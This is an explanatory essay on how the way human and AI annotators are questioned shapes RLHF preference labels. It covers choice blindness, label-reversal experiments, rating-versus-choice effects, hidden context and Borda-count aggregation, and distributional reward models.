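*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from the dataset that Anthropic released with its early assistant. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a written reason. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer and labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

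People often fail to notice when the option they rejected is presented to them as their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, and was then shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

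Wu used AI raters to work out which answer each written reason described.

| What the participant wrote | Trials |
|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit only the answer shown after the swap | 42 |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Gave only vague praise | 71 |

The clearest result is the 42 reasons that fit only the swapped answer. The annotators who gave them described merits of an answer they had just rejected, so these reasons cannot explain their choice. Developers who collect written reasons along with labels should therefore not treat a fluent reason as proof that the annotator chose carefully.

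The experiment shows much less about the original choice, which participants made before the swap and which an ordinary labelling system would have stored correctly. Wu did not ask people to compare the same pair again, so the 91% does not measure how often they would have changed their minds. The 69 reasons that fit the original answer suggest that many people remembered something about their preference, even though they did not object to the swap. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. The page also showed only one answer, whereas many professional labelling tools keep both on screen.

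Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, which suggests that many of the choices reflected weak preferences. People who barely prefer one answer have less reason to notice a swap. But disagreement between two people does not show that either would change their mind, which only a repeated comparison could test.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges, all models from 2024 and 2025. After a judge had compared two answers and explained its choice, Wu told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the judge's first reply contained only its choice, acceptance rose significantly for four models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 52%. Those four models apparently relied on their written reasons to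 spot the false claim. AI judges do not normally need to remember an earlier choice, so this matters mainly when a developer questions a judge over several turns.

### What unstable labels do to the scores

Wu also measured how much a reward model degrades when some of its training labels are wrong. Wu took 160,800 training comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two kinds of network on them, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Wu then tested both on comparisons with unaltered labels. The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

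Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell only slightly. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that the margin had halved.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A, and a random share s of all labels is reversed. The share of labels for A becomes

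p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, so that p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2).

As long as the share of reversed labels, s, is below one half, the observed preference p′ stays on the same side of 50% as the original preference p. With enough data, the scores therefore keep their order, and accuracy depends only on that order. But the gaps between scores shrink. If 16.3% of labels are reversed, a 95% preference for A becomes 80%, and the score gap falls from 2.94 to 1.41. An 80% preference becomes 70%, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.86.

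Halving the margin requires more instability than it first appears, because an annotator who answers at random still gives the original label half the time. Reversing 16% of labels is therefore like having annotators answer 33% of comparisons at random, and reversing 33% is like having them answer 65% at random. However, Wu notes that perhaps 10–15% of the dataset's labels are already wrong before any are reversed.

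In practice, noisy labels shrink the margin and also make the order less reliable, because the network learns from limited data. Wu had each DeBERTa or Gemma model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a model trained on unaltered labels to judge the picks. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Even the model trained at 50% gave its own picks increasingly high scores as the number of answers grew, and it still tended to score longer answers higher.

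Reversing labels at random is a mild test, because framing effects do not reverse them at random. When Wu instead reversed the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers were closest in score, the margin nearly disappeared. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. The first result probably overstates the effect of wavering annotators, because someone with no clear preference on a close pair would reverse the label about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in that group.

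### Frames that the reward model can see

A reward model can respond to a frame if the frame is part of its input. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) showed this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token (a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol) in its vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

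The scores for "best" and "greatest" were highly correlated, as expected for two wordings of the same question. With "worst", words with negative meanings got higher scores. On average, the models also distinguished more sharply between positive words when the question was positive, and between negative words when it was negative, although the negative effect appeared in only five of the ten models. Many tokens scored low on both "best" and "worst", and a few noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored high on both, so the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of those for "best".

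Christian and colleagues show that changing one word in the prompt, from "best" to "worst", can reorder a reward model's scores, so a reward model can represent a frame in the prompt. They compare this to human framing effects, but the two words ask for different things, so any good reward model should score the answers differently. The experiment therefore does not show that reward models have learned to be swayed by wording when the substance is the same.

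A reward model could also see the frames in the disease problem, because they are in the options themselves. It could score "200 people will be saved" 0.94 above the matching gamble and "400 people will die" 1.27 below its own, and so predict both the 72% and the 22%. The product rule would still be a problem if people compared the two certain outcomes directly. If people are indifferent between the two wordings of the gamble, these scores imply that 90% would prefer saving 200 of the 600 to letting 400 die. Many people who saw both options together would probably notice that they describe the same outcome.

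## How the question and the answer format change the label

An annotator's label for the same answers can depend on what the form asks for. A developer can ask which of two answers is better, ask for a score out of seven for each, or ask a narrower question, such as which answer is more helpful. Experiments with bets had shown by 1971 that people can rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. This contradicts procedure invariance, psychologists' term for the assumption that choosing and scoring give the same order, as they would if people reported a ranking they already had.

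### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students, who did not win or lose real money, first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

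The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. They chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases. The opposite happened in only 3%. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

No single ordering fits both responses from a student who chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. The choice requires r(safe) > r(long shot), and the prices require the reverse. If a developer trained a Bradley–Terry model on an equal mix of choice and price labels, the safe bet would win 31% of the comparisons and score 0.79 below the long shot. The model would then wrongly predict that most students choose the long shot, and it would underestimate the majority who price the long shot higher.

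Carelessness does not explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated what results to expect if each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, with a different error rate for each task. No combination of error rates fits the results. Students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. When 14 other students played for real money, after several chances to revise their answers, they still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and made the opposite reversal in 5%.

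Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount to win, which is an obvious starting point, and do not lower it enough to allow for the poor odds. A choice has no such starting point. In another of their experiments, with 49 pairs, the size of possible losses affected people's choices but not their prices, while the size of winnings affected prices but not choices. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes*, an eye-tracking study, supports this account because it found that people looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when pricing.

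The effect also occurs when people choose between earlier and later rewards. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people chose a smaller, earlier reward over a larger, later one 74% of the time but put a higher price on the earlier reward only 31% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether a reversal is a mistake. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) treats it as a clear bias, because one option cannot be both better and worse than another on the same measure. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought it could be a reasonable way to save effort. They interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and pointed out their inconsistency. Six readily changed an answer, three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit the reversal to take their winnings, and two refused.

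One of these students explained that the long shot seemed to have a different value when "it wasn't being compared with something". This suggests that showing people both options while they set prices might reduce the reversals, but *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (2024) found that making the comparison easier did not. Scores and choices may therefore still rank two answers differently, even when a labelling form shows them side by side.

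### Ratings and choices for AI answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether ratings and pairwise comparisons of AI answers agree. Annotators rated single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also compared pairs of the same answers and could call them equal. To check agreement, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. They did the same with labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI judge.

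The paper's text puts the rate of disagreement among people at 58% of 500 comparisons, but its detailed results give 59.4% for people and 58% for the AI judge. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format.

| Result of the two formats | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both call the answers equal | 13.3% | 27.7% |
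| One favours an answer and the other calls them equal | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

A seven-point scale produces some ties by rounding. If an annotator thinks one answer deserves 5.6 and another 6.4, both get a 6, but the annotator would still choose the second in a direct comparison. Such a tie does not contradict the choice, and Bansal and colleagues left ties out when they trained a reward model on choices. Reversals, where the two formats favour different answers, are more serious. When neither format gave a tie, people's labels reversed 34% of the time, compared with about half the time if the labels were unrelated.

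Annotators also disagree when they use the same format, so the format may not have caused all of the disagreement between human ratings and choices. Bansal and colleagues separately compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie on one side and a winner on the other as half an agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary differences between annotators could account for much of the 59% disagreement. The GPT-3.5-Turbo results are better evidence of a format effect because one model produced both sets of labels.

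Bansal and colleagues suggest that people apply different standards in the two formats: they rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing. But in one of their examples, annotators who compared the two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser one down. The format may well change which qualities people notice, but these examples do not show that either format generally favors dense answers.

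### The format used for testing affects which model wins

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. People then judged each pick against an answer from an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by rating each one.

| How people judged the answers | Gain from the model trained on ratings | Gain from the model trained on choices |
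|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Gains are in percentage points of win rate over a randomly picked Alpaca answer. The model trained on choices had an advantage of about 6 points when people judged by choosing, but none when they judged by rating. A coarser scale with more ties could explain why that model's gain shrank, but it should also have reduced the other model's gain, which hardly changed. The pattern was similar with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

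One reward model learned to predict a rating from 24,600 examples, while the other used the Bradley–Terry loss on a larger set of comparisons. Because the models differed in loss and amount of data as well as label format, the experiment cannot show that choices are better training data than ratings. It does show that a developer who collects choices and also tests with choices may measure a benefit that another reasonable test would not detect.

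### AI judges that compare and AI judges that score

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied the same decision for AI judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They asked four open models from the Llama and Qwen families to compare two answers or to score one answer from 1 to 7. In one test, both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt and the judges were told to consider nothing else, so a tie was the correct verdict. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases when they scored them separately, but called a tie in only 2–7% of cases when they compared them directly.

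Tripathi and colleagues then took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its factual content. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the direct comparisons and 9% of the rankings implied by scoring each answer separately.

A scale that usually gives both answers the same score would also produce few reversals, so the lower figure alone doesn't prove that scores are more accurate. Another test addresses this by pairing an answer that followed all the formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. Direct comparison and single scores both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but the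 accuracy of single scores barely changed.

This evidence supports using single scores for tasks with a checkable criterion. It is weaker for open-ended answers, where a confident tone may be part of what makes an answer good. The judges were also models from 2024, and the researchers left out the GPT family.

Judges that rank several answers at once can also show menu effects. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with another answer, D. The order of A and B reversed in 7–11% of cases when the replaced answer was last in the list and in 14–17% when it was first. Some of these pairs may be so close that any change to the judge's input would reverse them. Because the rate varied with the replaced answer's position, the effect does not depend only on the third answer's content.

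Adding a fixed correction for each format cannot reconcile ratings with choices, because the correction cancels out when the model subtracts one response's score from the other's. Multiplying the scores by a positive number for each format can make a preference stronger or weaker, but cannot reverse it. A model can represent reversals between formats only if the weight it gives to particular qualities, such as assertiveness or detail, depends on the format.

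### Two ways to judge a stretch of behaviour

The question itself can be ambiguous when people judge a sequence of actions, such as a clip of a car driving or part of a long task done by an AI agent. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare rules that people might use to answer "Which path do you prefer?" Suppose the person's values give each step a reward. One rule is to add up the rewards within each clip. This sum is the partial return, and

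P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(return of clip 1 − return of clip 2).

Most research on learning from human preferences assumes this rule. Another is to ask how good the decisions were. Let V*(s) be the most reward that someone can expect to collect from situation s onwards, and let Q*(s, a) be the most they can expect after taking action a there. The regret of a clip is what its actions gave up in total,

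regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps in the clip. The predicted preference is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

In the researchers' driving game, a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Suppose the car starts ten moves from the goal, so driving straight there earns 40 points. In clip 1, the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip 2, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins.

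| | Clip 1: away, with two coins | Clip 2: towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn afterwards | 37 | 43 |
| Total | 36 | 40 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Under the partial return rule, 88% of judgements should favour clip 1, whereas under the regret rule, 98% should favour clip 2. Two annotators with identical values could therefore give opposite labels. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will also infer those values incorrectly. For example, if people judge by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it may infer from their preference for the clip with fewer points that they dislike coins.

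This ambiguity matters less for ordinary chatbots than for long conversations and agents that work through many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training treats each answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the rules.

### Fitting people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose changing how people answer so that their labels fit the developer's existing model of human choice, instead of the usual approach of building a better model. They argue that any model will differ somewhat from how people choose, and that a developer may prefer a simple model even to a perfectly realistic one because it is easier to compute or needs fewer labels.

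They tested three ways to do this with the driving game, after teaching every participant the point values. Some people saw each clip's partial return or regret on screen, although nobody told them to use it. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised judging by it. For a third group, only the question changed. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judgements by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" judgements by regret.

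| Change | Intended rule | People with and without the change | Labels fitted the rule better | Learned rewards led to better driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Quantity shown | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
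| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the quantities worked, but developers can't normally do this, because calculating the quantities requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training people is more practical, and it changed the labels for both rules in the original game. However, the algorithm learned worse rewards from the labels of people trained to use partial return. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns.

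When people trained on the driving game moved to a new game with a spaceship, only the partial return training still had a clear effect on their labels. Those trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Regret training also had less room to improve the labels, because untrained people's labels in the new game already fitted regret better than trained people's labels fitted partial return, the standard assumption.

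Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, and its effects were small. The researchers tried it again in a version of the game where tunnels sent the car to random places, so that a good decision could turn out badly. In that version they also tested a rule based on outcomes, called change in expected return, which counts the rewards in the clip and the prospects at its end. Buying a lottery ticket and winning scores well under this rule, but the regret rule still counts the purchase as a mistake. Neither new question moved labels significantly towards its intended rule. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to outcomes, but it moved labels significantly towards regret.

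The significance tests probably overstate how certain these effects are. Outside the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the tests compared individual labels, about 50 from each person. Labels from one person are not independent, so 450 labels from nine people carry less information than 450 labels from different people.

### Whether this changes what is measured

One objection to fitting people to the model is that developers may end up measuring their own instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions change only how people express their values. That is true in their experiments because they gave participants the values and could check whether the algorithm recovered them. But annotators judging a poem or medical advice aren't given values. If they form a preference while answering, a new question may change the preference itself, and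 there is no known reward to compare it with.

The objection is weaker when the developer wants a judgement on a defined question. A person can judge that one path shows better decisions and the other has better immediate outcomes, just as a teacher can give separate marks for content and style. The developer must then use a formula that matches the question and avoid treating the answer as a general preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of label, because each contains information the other lacks.

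How far a developer may go in training annotators also depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*: annotators may extend the developer's own judgement, provide evidence, or have authority over how the system behaves. If they extend the developer's judgement, training them to follow a rule is unobjectionable. If they provide evidence, training is useful only when it makes that evidence more accurate. If they have authority, teaching them which answer is expected defeats the purpose of giving them a say.

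### People who know they are training an AI

Annotators usually know that their answers will train an AI system, and that knowledge can change what they do. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. According to TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, the 2023 experiment had 213 participants. Those who were told that their responses would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the others, and so gave up money to teach it fairness.

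*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five further studies by the same researchers. People again changed their behaviour when they believed they were training an AI, whether or not they stood to benefit from the result. The change persisted when they later played without training an AI. An annotator's habits from one labelling project may therefore carry over to the next.

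These participants gave up a real payoff when they rejected an offer, whereas an annotator loses nothing by preferring one answer to another, so the size of the effect does not carry over to labelling. The distinction between "What do I want?" and "What should an AI learn from me?" still applies, and a label does not show which question the annotator answered.

This kind of context is also harder to detect than a change of wording. If every annotator knows that the labels will train an AI, the context C never varies in the data, so the mutual information I(L; C | Z) is zero. A reward model can reach the lowest possible loss on these labels and still mispredict what the same people would choose as ordinary users. A developer would need to collect labels from people who did not think they were training anything, or compare the labels with choices made during normal use, to find the difference.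 The annotators' answers may still be the better guide if the developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave.

### Labelling as survey design

Survey researchers have long known that the way a question is asked can change the answer. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, because developers select people, question them and combine their answers. They also compare it to content moderation, because the results determine what a system may say. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour means and then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements, so the labels partly reflect the developer's rules. Their criticism of current practice is based on OpenAI's public documents since 2017.

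D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current projects fall short of survey standards in several respects. One is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to. If annotators reward confidence, "Which answer is better?" measures accuracy poorly, even when the annotators agree with one another. Another is the definition of the population, since a developer who hasn't decided whose preferences to measure can't say whether the annotators represent those people. The researchers also find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge either point.

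The survey comparison suggests randomly assigning annotators to different questions and answer formats, and recording the format with every label. As with reworded prompts, some annotators would also need to repeat the same question in the same format, to measure how often labels change anyway. Few of these studies ran this test in full, and the 59% figure for ratings and choices lacks the baseline from exact repeats.

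## Judgements that depend on a purpose or person the model is not told about

Even if a developer asks all annotators the same question and has them answer in the same format, their labels can depend on information the reward model never receives. Two annotators may picture different readers for the same medical advice, or may want different things from an assistant. Training combines their judgements into one score per answer. This can rank an answer first even though most annotators prefer another, and it takes little account of how much each person cares. Developers can instead have the model predict a range of scores for each answer, or add the missing purpose to its input.

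### How one score combines different judgements

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of hidden context, which is information that affects an annotator's label but isn't given to the reward model. They write the value of answer A as u(A, z), where z is the hidden context, and assume that in any one context the annotator picks the answer with the higher value. This context can be the annotator's identity, the goal the annotator had in mind, a fact missing from the dataset, or a lapse of judgement.

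In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to leave it out. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

The earlier reversals occurred because Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any hidden context, if annotators compare every pair equally often and the scores can take any values. They call the average win rate the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

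The proof is short. Let p(A, X) be the share of labels that prefer A to X. At the lowest possible loss, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(X)) = Σ p(A, X),

where both sums run over the other answers X. Now add 1/2 to each side, as if A had also tied with itself. The left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so a higher score must go with a higher total on the right. Dividing that total by the number of rivals gives the average win rate.

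Suppose annotators rank three answers to a medical question. Answer A is technical, B is plain, and C is plain but vaguer than B. The 55% of annotators who have a doctor in mind rank them A, B, C from best to worst, while the 45% who have a patient in mind rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
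| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A majority of annotators prefer answer A to B and to C, but B has the highest Borda count because every annotator prefers it to C. The trained reward model therefore scores B above A by 0.53 and predicts that only 37% of annotators prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, A scores highest. Adding a slightly worse copy of an answer causes the same reversal, and in that case the hidden context is the reader whom annotators imagine.

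The result also depends on how often each answer appears in the data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a version of the Borda count that weights each rival by how often the developer samples it. If A and B are equally common and the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, B outranks A once C makes up more than 10% of the answers. A policy that often writes vague answers could therefore change which of the two better answers scores higher.

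If each pair has only one label, RLHF does agree with the majority, according to a result by Xiao and colleagues reported in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). An answer that wins all its comparisons has a win rate of 100%, which no other answer can exceed. But one annotator is weak evidence about everyone else, and in the example that annotator would prefer B to A 45% of the time.

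Reward models may fail in a worse way when they cannot give each answer any score independently of the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about models whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer trains only one linear layer on top of a frozen network. Standard training can make such a model rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which a Borda count never does.

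### What comparisons leave out

Suppose the grant information is worth −1 to 80% of the college applicants, who find it a minor nuisance, and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, so including it does more good than harm, but 80% of the labels count against it.

No training method can always recover an answer's average value across people from such labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations. Answer A is worth 0 to everyone in both. In the first population, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Half of each population prefers B, so both produce the same labels, even though B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second.

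This argument assumes that someone with a slight preference picks the preferred answer as reliably as someone with a strong one. If people choose less consistently when they care less, the labels carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Under an assumption of this kind, *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that the best answer's average value is at most a fixed multiple of the Borda winner's. There is no such limit without that assumption.

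Hidden context can also be harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, independently for each answer, the scores still rank answers by average value. The ranking can differ when hidden context affects some answers much more than others, as income does with the grant. But average value isn't always the right target. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the grant but also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views.

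### Two conditions with the same name

When C reverses the order of A and B, the scores violate a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. The condition requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on how each person orders those two. Borda count can violate it even if C stays in the data. Suppose the 45% who rank the answers B, C, A change to B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A's Borda count rises from 0.55 to 0.775, which puts it ahead of B.

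Economists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for both Arrow's condition and Luce's axiom, but either can fail while the other holds. Luce's axiom says that the odds of people choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the menu. In the medical example, people who see all three answers choose A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, exactly as they would if C were missing. These choices satisfy the axiom, so the reversal comes entirely from the way training combines the labels. A labelling study that finds no menu effects therefore doesn't show that irrelevant answers can't affect the scores. Conversely, majority voting on pairs satisfies Arrow's condition even when near-copies split their supporters and break Luce's axiom, because the vote uses only people's order of the two answers.

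Annotators can also exploit the failure by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% falsely reported that they preferred C to B, the Borda counts would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, so their favourite, A, would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic labelling among the weaknesses to expect in RLHF. Annotators must care about the outcome and understand the rule to label strategically, and an assistant's users are more likely to do both than paid crowdworkers are.

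*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests Arrow's condition in a simulation where a third option reversed the result of RLHF but not that of a maximal lottery. In the simulated population, two of every five people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, but red has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to green. The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour.

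A maximal lottery is the best strategy in a game where two players each name a colour and the player whose colour more people prefer wins the difference in votes. A player who names blue cannot lose, with or without green as an option, so adding green does not change the best strategy. If majority preferences form a cycle, every colour loses to some other colour, and the best strategy is to choose among them at random. With three people whose rankings formed a cycle, the lottery policy named each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

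Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can always satisfy the condition, respect unanimous preferences and prevent any one person from controlling the result. The theorem does not apply to maximal lotteries, because they return probabilities instead of a ranking. They do not solve the problem of preference strength, since in the college example the lottery would always leave out the grant. The experiment used artificial labels and one-word answers, so it confirms the theory but does not show how often such reversals occur with real preference data.

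### A distribution in place of one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the comparisons but have the network predict a distribution of values for each answer, so that a developer can see where hidden context matters. In one version, the network gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and training lowers

−log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²)).

A large standard deviation moves the prediction towards 50%, so answers that win and lose unpredictably get a wide distribution. In the other version, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values, so the distribution can have more than one peak.

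They tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Because the prompts largely reveal which standard applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and checked how it scored a safe and a harmful answer to each of 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how often it gave the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt the higher score.

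| Training labels | Score used for ranking | Favoured the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean of normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | 1st percentile of normal distribution | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Mean of ten-value distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
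| Both | 1st percentile of ten-value distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, which penalises answers on which the two standards conflict. Ranking by the mean did worse than the single score, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. With the 1st percentile, the number of harmful answers that scored higher fell from 47 to 25 for the ten-value version, but only to 38 for the normal version, a small change on 187 prompts.

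The distributions also showed that the labels mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in value the visible text explained. In the version that used normal distributions, the text explained 89% of the variation with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both.

Ranking by the low end worked because one of the conflicting standards was safety. In the college example, it would push the grant information down further, because that information varies more in value than most content and its low end reflects the majority's annoyance. If a developer has recorded which standard each label used, it is more direct to train two separate models and combine their scores.

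### Whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement

The researchers created much of the hidden context in that experiment by relabelling the data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements that arose naturally in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. After excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Among the disagreements they examined by hand, answer length contributed to 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%.

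They then tested whether reward models could tell these pairs from pairs that annotators agreed on. The measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detecting disagreement, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting disagreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
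| Single score (Bradley–Terry) | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, revised | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

A single score did not help detect disagreement, even when the model was trained on every annotator's label. The normal-distribution version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2023 method detected it weakly and was much less accurate at predicting preferences. The revised method restored the accuracy. It also learns from ties and from how strongly people prefer an answer, and it allows the values of similar answers to be correlated. But even the best result is far from reliable. AI judges did not reflect disagreement either. A judge that could declare a tie picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs, compared with 73% of pairs where annotators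 agreed on a winner.

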